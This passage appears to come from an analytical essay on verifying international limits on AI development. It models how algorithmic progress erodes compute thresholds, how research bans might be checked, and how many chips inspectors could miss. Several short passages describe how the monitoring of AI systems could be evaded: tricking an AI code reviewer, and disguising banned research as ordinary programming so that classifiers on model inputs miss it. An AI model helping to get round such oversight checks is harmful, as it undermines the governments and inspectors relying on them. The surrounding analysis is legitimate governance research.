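Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, makes the same criticism and adds that China could steal the accumulated methods, which would probably end the slowdown abruptly. Stein-Perlman would rather limit AI research itself, preferably by capping compute, or otherwise by requiring a delay before deployment. Stein-Perlman also thinks the loss is easy to manipulate, because a developer could make a model's predictions worse while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that limiting pretraining alone is not enough and favors stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules.

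Several OpenAI employees answered that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the measure could be adjusted. A member of METR's staff, quoted by Mowshowitz, offered a better defence, saying that loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Efficiency gains explain a large part of the recent acceleration, and under a fixed compute limit each gain lets developers train a more capable model. A loss limit prevents this, at least in pretraining.

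This is a good argument for using a loss limit to hold back the lawful frontier, but it does not answer Anthropic's objection, because the limit does not slow the research that makes hidden chips more useful. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues more generally that a restriction should target the part of AI development that creates the risk. For a covert project, that part is the research. A treaty with a loss limit would also need to cap research compute to keep the significant quantity from falling as fast as it would without restrictions.

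### An estimate of g under a slowdown

The table shows the values of g for the slowdowns discussed so far. Halving the speed of research reduces g to its square root, just as doubling it squares g.

| Form of slowdown | g if it would otherwise be 3 | g if it would otherwise be 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators halve the speed of research | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Research compute cut to a fifth, σ = 2.58 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
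| Research compute cut to a fifth, σ = 1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Research compute cut to a fifth, σ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Research compute cut to a fifth, σ near 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Compute growth slowed from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Chip restrictions that buy 15 to 30 years | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

A reasonable estimate for g under a slowdown is therefore 1.3 to 4, with 2 as a working value. Nobody has observed AI research under restrictions like these, so the range is no more reliable than its assumptions. At g = 2, a requirement of 320 H100e would take about four years and four months to fall to 16, compared with 16 months at the unrestricted working value of 10. It would take about two years at g = 4 and more than eleven at g = 1.3.

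The estimate also assumes that the agreement stops AI labour from growing freely. If compute and labour are close substitutes (σ = 2.58) and AI systems multiply research labour tenfold, research would run at about 4.2 times its present speed despite the cut in compute, and a g of 3 would rise to about 100. Nothing close to that has happened yet, and limits on parallel work would probably prevent it. But if an agreement restricted experiments without restricting the chips that run AI researchers, its success would depend on σ being low, which we cannot confirm from existing data.

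## What would still cut the requirement after a research ban?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would outlaw the research that does most to lower the significant quantity. But a ban cannot undo existing discoveries, and some research would probably continue in secret or under another name. Some of what remains would lower the significant quantity only once, and the parties could allow for that when they first set the tolerance. Some would keep lowering it, which would keep eroding the margin.

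### What the draft agreement bans

Article VIII of the draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The rule on training applies to improvements that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed, so small gains appear to stay legal. Small gains add up, as in the NanoGPT speedrun contest, where the average record cut training time by only about 4%, but 77 records together made training 31 times as fast.

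*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier and stricter text. It would restrict any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, however small, and all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning. The newer draft restricts research into other paradigms only if it would bring superintelligence closer.

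Research on specific applications stays legal, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Companies could also keep running existing models under supervision. Restricted research is either "controlled", which governments must monitor, or "prohibited", which governments must prevent and nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish.

It is less clear whether people could keep improving the software around a finished model. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes data curation and data generation but leaves out anything that does not change the model's parameters, such as prompting. However, the draft's commentary says the ban should also cover advances in inference.

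A Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body, with a representative from every member country, would decide which class a project belongs to. In an emergency, the body's director-general could redraw the boundary at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could keep a newly dangerous line of research legal. The earlier text would require only a majority of a 15-member council.

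### How inspectors would check

Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the frontier of AI. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

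Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms for checking or supporting such a ban. The main ones are:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Needs an insider who is willing to talk |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret projects, through hiring, chip rentals and communications | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
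| Interviews and lie detection | Banned work by known researchers | Polygraphs are not a proven screening tool |
| Automated review of code | Banned methods at declared companies | Companies may withhold code or trick the reviewing AI |
| Review of training runs | New methods in use on monitored chips | Does not reach hidden chips |
| Monitoring of what models are asked to do | AI systems doing banned research | Users can disguise the work, and a few unmonitored chips are enough to run a model |
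| Tests of new models | Unexplained gains in capability | Needs access to the model, and the cause of a gain may be unclear |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services would probably be the best way to find covert projects, and automated monitoring the best way to watch declared companies. An existing model for whistleblowing is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Monitoring how chips are used still needs a lot of development. Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban overall.

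Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100e, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

Reviewing training runs would stop a covert team from making a discovery on a small hidden cluster and then using it on a large monitored one. It would not stop a team that also does its final training on hidden chips, which is the violator the tolerance is meant to guard against. A ban would therefore have to work mostly by deterrence. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to 1% to 10% of its previous level.

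### Methods and models that already exist

Some methods known only inside AI companies would survive a ban. Scher expects outsiders to know what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. A six-month lead would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 if g was 3 before the ban, and by a factor of 3.2 if it was 10. The companies may also have ideas they have not yet used. One explanation of OpenAI's sudden progress in 2026 is that it applied two years of accumulated research at once. If g was 10, applying one year of unused research would cut the compute needed to a tenth.

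This drop happens only once, because the ban stops the companies from adding to their stock of methods. A government that can call on its own companies' staff could have the methods on the first day. Other violators would need a leak or a defector, so for them the drop might come later and in several steps. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect. A large library of training tasks is probably harder to steal than a new optimiser.

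Published methods also take time to spread. Speedrun contestants, for example, made large gains from techniques that were already known. A covert team that starts behind the best public recipe can make such gains in its first year or two, but only once.

The same applies to engineering. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that tuning software for particular chips might speed up a hasty first version about 20-fold, and might still bring a threefold gain many months later. But at the 40% utilisation assumed so far, even perfect software would cut the number of chips needed only by a factor of 2.5.

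Released models could cause the largest drop in the requirement. If further training of a published model is enough to reach the dangerous capability, a 90-day run at the draft's lower limit for such training needs 32 H100e instead of 320. Published weights cannot be recalled. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models, at about a terabyte, fit on one ordinary hard drive, and that nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone.

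A covert project could also learn from models whose weights are secret. The draft would let companies keep selling access to existing models, so the project could buy their answers through ordinary accounts and train on them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives this technique, called distillation, as one reason developers catch up with a known capability so quickly. A commenter on that post pointed out that this makes the fast rates less worrying, because somebody has to train the expensive teacher model first. Nobody could lawfully train new teachers under a ban on large training runs. Distillation would help a violator approach the level of the best existing model, but the saving would not repeat every year.

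Released weights also make later discoveries more dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one participant warned that a new technique might raise existing open models to a dangerous level. Such a technique could make thousands of harmless copies dangerous at once, without any new pretraining.

### Research that would continue

Legal work in neighbouring fields would keep slowly reducing the requirement. People who build driverless cars or search for drugs use many of the same optimisers and network designs as people who build language models, so their improvements could carry over. Improvements to general software would help too. Byrnes mentions that a newer version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, made speedrun training 9% faster.

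The effect is probably small. Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm of language models, leaving out the transformer itself, has improved by about 30% a year since 2018, with the whole field working on it. Legal work at a tenth of that pace would add about 3% a year. If the largest advances need a lot of compute, as Josephson argues, a small project in another field is also less likely to find the next one by accident.

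Secret state research would cut the requirement faster, though only for the state that conducts it. Barnett expects that governments unwilling to open military data centres to inspectors may also refuse access to classified research. Without that access, even a government with no secret programme cannot prove that it has none. However, a government would find it hard to recruit many top researchers without anyone noticing.

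Scher's guess about the remaining research effort gives a rough value for g. If E is the share of effort that survives the ban, then

g under the ban = (g before the ban)^(E^λ)

Here λ measures how strongly the speed of research depends on effort. At λ = 1, a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the speed. A lower value is plausible because researchers at rival companies often duplicate each other's work, so losing a given fraction of them slows research by a smaller fraction.

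| Remaining effort | g before the ban | g under the ban, λ = 1 | g under the ban, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.26 | 2.1 |

The bottom row is probably too high for any single violator, because Scher's percentages describe all the research that continues anywhere, and secret projects cannot share their results. One of Plan A's authors, imagining a world that had dismantled its chip industry, supposed that a covert project with 100,000 chips might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 over ten years, which is a g of 1.26 to 1.58. This falls within the same range, though it is an illustration in an online comment and not a forecast. Another participant doubted that the project would last that long. They put the chance that spies would find it at over 70% and noted that most chips may break after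 about five years.

AI systems that do research could keep g well above these values. Most AI research today needs both expert staff and chips, but Scher points out that once AI can do the experts' work, chips alone are enough. AI researchers can also be copied, and interviews and offers of asylum can't be used to detect their work. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is out of date if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026.

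Ryan Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research gives an estimate of how much AI labour could speed up a covert project. If g was 10 before the ban, a project with 1% of today's research compute and 1% of today's labour would have a g of 1.02. With the same compute, g would be 1.3 if AI gave the project as much labour as the whole field has today, and 2.8 if AI gave it ten times that much.

A project of that size would be hard to hide. If a tenth of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips are used for research, 1% of the research chips is 20,000, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres half that size. But the project could get its AI labour from lawful models, by disguising its questions as ordinary programming, and keep its own chips for experiments. Inspectors would then depend on classifiers to recognise banned research in the models'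 inputs and outputs, and users already find ways around similar filters.

Scher suggests preventing the problem by not training models that are good at AI research. For example, developers might have to keep code below 5% of the training data. That could work for future models, but it comes too late for capable models whose weights are already public. The requirement would also fall faster if a covert project used its discoveries to build models that are better at AI research, which would then make more discoveries.

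### The dispute over banning research

Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. How long they could do so without those restrictions depends on the agreement's starting margin. At an unrestricted g of 10, a requirement of 320 H100e takes 16 months to fall to 16 H100e, so "a few months" is too pessimistic in that case. It is about right for an agreement whose tolerance is already close to the significant quantity.

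Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a possible exception in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They write that if AI chip production halted worldwide, limits on research "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". They add that this depends on how soon the halt begins, but it also depends on g. If superintelligence needs 33,000 times today's effective compute and the stock of chips stays fixed, better algorithms alone would supply the whole increase in nine and a half years at a g of 3. A delay of decades would therefore require the chip shortage to slow research a great deal as well.

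Scher and colleagues give more weight to unexpected drops in the requirement than to its average rate of decline. If the requirement fell exactly threefold each year, governments would see the agreement weakening and could respond, but a single large discovery might give no warning. Better inspections would do less to answer this argument for a ban than any other, because inspectors cannot prepare for a method nobody has thought of.

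They still call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". A ban on teaching and publishing certain ideas restricts speech, and its legality in the United States is uncertain. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether that doctrine is constitutional. Scher also warns that governments could use the tools for checking a ban to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate science.

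Allowing research would also reduce liberty. If algorithms keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and a government that relies on compute limits would have to monitor them too. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. A ban puts thousands or tens of thousands of specialists under surveillance so that governments do not have to watch everyone who owns a computer. This trade is attractive only if the ban works, since a failed ban could lead to both kinds of surveillance.

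Plan A would require companies to publish their research, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the plan argued for secrecy instead. Researchers will probably find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, the commenter said, and if they publish it, rules for large data centres will not help. The commenter wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, make passing it on a serious crime, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The precedent was the secrecy the United States has kept around military radar since the Second World War. The commenter considered a drastic slowdown in research to be most of the benefit of such rules, because progress in most fields has come from people giving their discoveries away. Google's publication of the transformer is an example in AI.

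One of Plan A's authors replied that such rules would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' safety claims. The author was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and somebody found a way to limit the harm. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for openness on the grounds that people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them. The commenter was not persuaded, and thought that the evidence that AI is dangerous is already available and that more published research will not change the minds of people who have looked at it and remain unconvinced.

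*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* includes a scenario that shows both a benefit and a risk of making all research public. A company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning after its release. Because the research is public, experts around the world notice quickly and debate whether to allow it, but any covert project reads about the breakthrough at the same time.

Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories, as the commenter proposed, both governments will learn of an extremely efficient algorithm, and each could then run it in secret. The commenter replied that this would still be better than publication, but even so put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. The commenter saw the benefit of secrecy as the extra time before anyone made the discovery. Limits on publication would keep new methods from private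 groups and smaller states, but not from the two governments with the most chips. A ban on the research itself would deal with this problem better, if both governments obeyed it.

The remaining problem with a strict ban is its effect on safety research. Plan A says it is probably impossible to make advanced AI safe without some algorithmic progress as a side effect. If so, the ban would also block part of the work that is supposed to make it unnecessary one day. The commenter replied that the most valuable safety research is theoretical and will need almost no compute for decades. Who is right depends on whether researchers can learn to control advanced systems without building them, which is still an open question. A regulator could avoid some of the conflict by classing safety experiments as controlled research, but this would raise g slightly.

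### An estimate of g under a ban

A ban needs a model with two parts:

Q(t) = Q0 / (d × g^t)

Here d is the combined one-time drop from unpublished methods, better engineering and existing models. Multiplying the largest figures for the three gives a factor of 250, but the three overlap, since a released model already contains many of the methods its developer used. A factor of 10 is a reasonable planning value. It should be lower for a capability far beyond any existing model, and lower still if the parties have already allowed for released models in Q0.

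For the continuing fall, a reasonable range for g is 1.05 to 1.6, with 1.2 as a working value. The low end applies if deterrence works and little more than legal research continues, and the high end applies if a capable state runs a programme. At g = 1.2, a requirement of 320 H100e takes about 16 years to fall to 16. If the requirement drops tenfold at the start, the rest of the fall takes less than four years. So for roughly the first decade, the methods and models a violator inherits matter more than continued research.

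The weakest assumption is that research effort stays below a tenth of its present level. It rests on Scher's informal guess about how people respond to the threat of prison, which does not apply to AI systems. If a covert project with 1% of today's research compute could get ten times today's research labour from AI, g would be about 2.8 instead of 1.2. The requirement would then fall from 320 to 16 in about three years, even without a drop at the start.

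## When would the significant quantity fall below the error of a chip inventory?

A chip count can no longer support an agreement once the compute it may have missed is enough for the prohibited activity. The time until then, the *crossing time*, depends on the significant quantity at the start, the inventory error and g. Reasonable working values for g are 10 if research continues, 2 if governments slow it and 1.2 if they ban it. There are fewer estimates of the inventory error, and most are large.

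### How many chips could a count miss?

Most AI chips are easy to find. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre sales. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how inspectors would look for the other chips under Plan A. Nobody can hide a data centre the size of a small city that uses the output of an entire power plant. Inspectors would trace smaller sites through the customer records of Nvidia and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

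This percentage applies to the chips that exist when the agreement begins, so the amount of missing compute depends on the starting date. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them. At the end of 2025 the world had roughly 22 million H100e, so 1.5% was about 330,000. Plan A assumes a stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million.

The secret Chinese project with 500,000 H100e is an assumption for one branch of the story, not an estimate of everything inspectors could miss. The AI Futures Project separately estimated that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) if it started preparing a year before the deal. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100e, three times what the project in the story has.

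Alexander also makes the much stronger claim that the United States could be confident of finding at least 98.5% of China's own chips. China held about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If its share is similar when the deal begins and it hides 1.4% of the world's compute, it is hiding about 15% of its own, so a count that looks accurate worldwide can still be poor in the country that inspectors worry about most.

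Undeclared work on declared chips adds to the problem. A participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* quotes the plan's target for checking declared sites as 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute. The remaining 0.1% of a stock of 200 million H100e is 200,000 H100e.

### Chips smuggled into China

Estimates of smuggling show how well outsiders can count hidden chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

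The estimate combines two calculations. Researchers can look for evidence of smuggling where chips leave the lawful supply chain or where they are sold in China. For the first calculation, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. Epoch reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

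The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and got a median of 700,000 H100e. The final figure is an average of the two results, weighted toward the evidence from indictments.

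The detection rate is the weakest input. The assumed range is 10% to 80%, and the central value draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Averaging the two calculations narrows the interval, but that is justified only if their errors are largely independent, and several of the same cases appear in both. Earlier estimates are compatible with Epoch AI's. CNAS put the number for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer calculation from CNAS, so the three estimates are not independent.

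Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. Even so, the gap at this one company is larger than the number of chips that Barnett thinks a frontier training run needs.

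The inventory error differs from the smuggled total because China could probably find many of these chips if it joined an agreement and cooperated. Reselling them is legal there, and dealers advertise openly. The United States would still have to judge whether China had declared everything. If American inspectors expected 660,000 smuggled H100e and China declared exactly that many, they could not rule out another 900,000. The width of the interval therefore matters more than its midpoint. Barnett adds that even an honest government has to prove to its rivals that it has no hidden chips, and that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand.

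The estimates refer to different stocks and dates:

| Estimate | H100e | World stock at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips not located under Plan A (1.5%), if it began at the end of 2025 | 330,000 | 22 million |
| Chips not located under Plan A (1.5%), 2029 | 3 million | 200 million |
| Possible Chinese diversion, AI Futures Project | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 200 million |
| Covert project in one branch of Plan A | 500,000 | 200 million |
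| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025, Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 22 million |

### Calculating the crossing time

In the basic model, the significant quantity falls to the inventory error, U, when Q0 / g^t = U. Solving for t gives the crossing time:

t = ln(Q0/U) / ln g

As an illustration, take Q0 to be 100,000 H100e, the upper end of Barnett's range for a frontier training run. That many H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An inventory error of 1,000 H100e would mean missing one chip in 22,000 of the stock at the end of 2025, which is far better than any published estimate. An error of 16 is close to the best possible under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored. The crossing times in years are:

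| g | What it represents | U = 1,000 | U = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Research continues, working value | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Research continues at the slow end of the range, or a weak slowdown | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 2 | Research slowed, working value | 6.6 | 13 |
| 1.5 | A strict slowdown, or a ban that a capable state evades | 11 | 22 |
| 1.2 | Research banned, working value | 25 | 48 |
| 1.1 | A ban that nearly everyone obeys | 48 | 92 |

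A g of 3, which is separate from the working values, matches the 2024 study of pretraining loss. Cutting research compute to a fifth could lower g from 3 to 1.5, and a ban that leaves a tenth of the research effort in place could lower it to about 1.1.

The figures for a ban are too optimistic in one respect, because they leave out the one-time drop from existing methods and models. If that drop is tenfold, the crossing time for an error of 1,000 falls from 25 years to 13 at g = 1.2, and from 48 to 24 at g = 1.1.

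Using an error of 16 H100e also assumes that nobody can combine small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100e total more than 1,000 H100e, and Barnett lists training across many permitted clusters as one way an agreement could fail. If such training became practical, the column for an error of 1,000 would be the better guide, even if inspectors had found every larger site.

Alexander thinks Plan A has to achieve its aims before "a few decades are up". By then, academic hardware may be enough to train a dangerous AI, and anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. If such a machine has 1,000 H100e and Q0 is 100,000, the agreement lasts 30 years only if g is below about 1.17. Keeping g that low would probably require banning research, which Plan A only tries to slow.

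### What changes the result most

Nobody knows Q0 to within a factor of ten. Multiplying it by ten adds ln(10)/ln(g) years to the crossing time, which is one year at g = 10 and 24 years at g = 1.1. With an inventory error of 1,000 H100e, the crossing times in years are:

| Q0 in H100e | g = 10 | g = 3 | g = 1.5 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 11 | 48 |
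| 1 million | 3.0 | 6.3 | 17 | 72 |

A mistake about Q0 makes little difference when research is fast, because the agreement has only a few years in any case, but under a ban it changes the result by decades. The length of the training run matters in the same way. A violator who can train for a year instead of 90 days needs only about a quarter as many chips, which shortens the crossing time by about seven months at g = 10 and nearly 15 years at g = 1.1.

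For some plausible starting values, the significant quantity is already below the inventory's error. This is true if the error is 1,000 H100e and the 320 H100e needed for a 90-day run at the draft agreement's limit are enough to be dangerous. If the error were 16 H100e, the significant quantity would take 31 years to fall below it at g = 1.1.

Better inspections also delay the crossing more when research is slow. Halving the inventory error delays it by less than four months at g = 10, about 20 months at g = 1.5, and about seven years at g = 1.1. A government that spends heavily on finding hidden chips therefore gains little time if research continues at full speed.

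All of the published estimates of missing chips are much higher than 1,000. A covert project with 500,000 H100e, as in Plan A, would exceed a Q0 of 100,000 before algorithms improve at all, so the formula gives a negative crossing time. A count with an error that large can protect only against projects that need far more than 500,000 H100e. For the count to remain useful for ten years, Q0 would have to be about 3 million H100e at g = 1.2, 29 million at g = 1.5, and 30 billion at g = 3. The last figure is 150 times the world stock that Plan A assumes for 2029.

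The formula also treats the inventory error as fixed. If the error changes by a factor of u each year, the crossing time becomes

t = ln(Q0/U) / ln(g × u)

A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion suggested that hidden stocks might shrink if chip production is restricted, because owners may wear the chips out or sell them to a buy-back scheme, staff may change their minds and talk, and intelligence agencies have more time to search. If half of the hidden chips disappear every five years, the fraction remaining after each year, u, is about 0.87. With Q0 at 100,000 and the starting error U at 1,000, the crossing time at g = 1.2 rises from 25 years to more than 100, and at g = 1.1 the significant quantity never falls below the error. At g = 10 the crossing time rises by less than two months. A violator could reduce the losses by keeping chips switched off until better methods arrive, which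 would also make the chips harder to find.

If the error instead grows with the world's stock of chips, u is above 1. If the stock grows 1.5-fold a year and g is 2, the crossing time falls from 6.6 years to 4.2.

### Why Plan A still expects a decade

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project using the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. This doesn't contradict the result for a Q0 of 100,000. That quantity is enough to repeat a frontier training run, while the AI Futures Project estimates how long a covert project would take to get from the AI of 2030 to superintelligence, which requires a great deal of research as well as training.

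In the version of *AI 2040* where countries race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause would have begun. The covert project seems to need until about 2044. A participant in the discussion of the scenario was baffled and asked why one year of work should take more than ten, especially when Plan A requires companies to publish their research.

One of the plan's authors replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and the covert project has very little. About half of the 200 million H100e go to AI research, so a project with 500,000 has a two-hundredth of the world's research compute. The author expects some algorithmic progress to leak, but less than if lawful AI improved mainly through better methods.

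The reply can be tested with a simple calculation. Suppose that superintelligence needs one more year of research by all 100 million H100e, and that the covert project can use each published improvement as soon as it appears. If the speed of research is proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years without new methods. With them, it needs T years, where

(g^T − 1) / ln g = 200

Research may depend less strongly on compute. If its speed is proportional to the square root of compute, a project with a two-hundredth of the chips is only 14 times slower. The next table shows the years needed in both cases, with g as the rate of improvement that reaches the covert project:

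| g | Speed proportional to compute | Speed proportional to the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no leaks) | 200 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

One year of the world's work could well take a small project ten years or more, but only if few improvements leak. In the first case, g has to stay below about 1.6, and in the second below about 1.14, a limit closer to a ban than to the slowdown in Plan A. At g = 2, the working value for a slowdown, the covert project needs five to seven years.

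A larger hidden stock shortens the time further. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for Chinese diversion is 1.5 million H100e. With that stock, the covert project would need about eight years in the first case and five in the second at g = 1.5.

Other considerations favour the plan, such as the difficulty of recruiting experts in secret and the smaller savings that some methods offer in small runs. The plan also predicts that somebody would find the project. It rates detection of a project with 500,000 H100e as very likely even with ordinary methods, and predicts that by 2040 better lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks on AI systems would make it possible to be very confident that no such project exists. That confidence depends on technology that nobody has yet shown to work at the required standard. Without it, the plausible range seems to be about 5 to 10 years, with a decade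 at the upper end.

### The time left to respond

A hidden project may become a threat before it reaches superintelligence. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long a country would have to react if its rival secretly broke a pause. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower's progress is

speed = own research + δ × gap

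The gap is the difference in capability between the leader and the follower. The follower closes a share δ of it, about 10.6%, each month by copying the leader. Copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

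A response helps only if inspectors discover the cheating within this window. If they make m discoveries a month on average and the window is w months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. With these payoffs, cheating is not worthwhile when mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

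Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. The gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 and each unit of m costs 27, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. The window therefore has to be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and after that the countries can no longer support the agreement voluntarily.

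Changing the assumptions moves the date:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| Base example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
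| Equal rivals, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |

The figure of 31.8 months is close to the end of the example's 36-month pause. After that point, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up, so the model no longer applies. Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, and Gan concludes that whether it could last that long would depend on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and shared safety research.

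The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The result that a growing stock of chips shortens the window is more reliable than any of the dates. An agreement that is supportable in this model can still be quite unsafe. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance has a 68% chance of succeeding, and countries comply only because its expected reward is no better than that of cooperating.

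Gan's 12 months and Plan A's decade are compatible, although both concern a project with little compute. In Gan's model, the follower's own research amounts to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, which is close to the 1.5% of chips that could not be located under Plan A. But the follower only has to match a leader that has stopped six months ahead, rather than reach superintelligence, and it can copy most of what it needs. In the base example, the leader still reaches the end of the model's capability scale first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. The 12-month window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because a country could use it in a war.

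### Adding better algorithms to the model

Gan's model tracks the growth of compute during the pause but has no separate term for better methods. One can add them by replacing compute with effective compute, so that research capacity grows each year by a factor of

(growth in compute × g)^0.5

In the base example, compute grows fourfold a year. If g is also 4, effective compute grows 16-fold a year, doubling every three months. Gan finds that at this rate the agreement stops being supportable at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. At g = 10, effective compute doubles every nine to ten weeks, so the date would come earlier still. At g = 1.2, it doubles every 5.3 months and the date hardly changes.

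If research continues, the window keeps shrinking even after chip production stops. With a fixed number of chips and a g of 4, effective compute grows as fast as in the base example, so the agreement again lasts 18.9 months. If g is 1.2 instead, the window would take more than ten years to shrink to 6.9 months.

Here, g should include only improvements made after the pause begins. The follower's copying of the leader's existing methods is already part of δ, and counting it again in g would make the window appear to close too soon. The calculation also assumes that a cheating country gets new methods as soon as they exist. If a pause stops lawful research and the cheating country has to find improvements alone, g should be the value for its own secret programme.

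## Should the tolerance tighten on a schedule?

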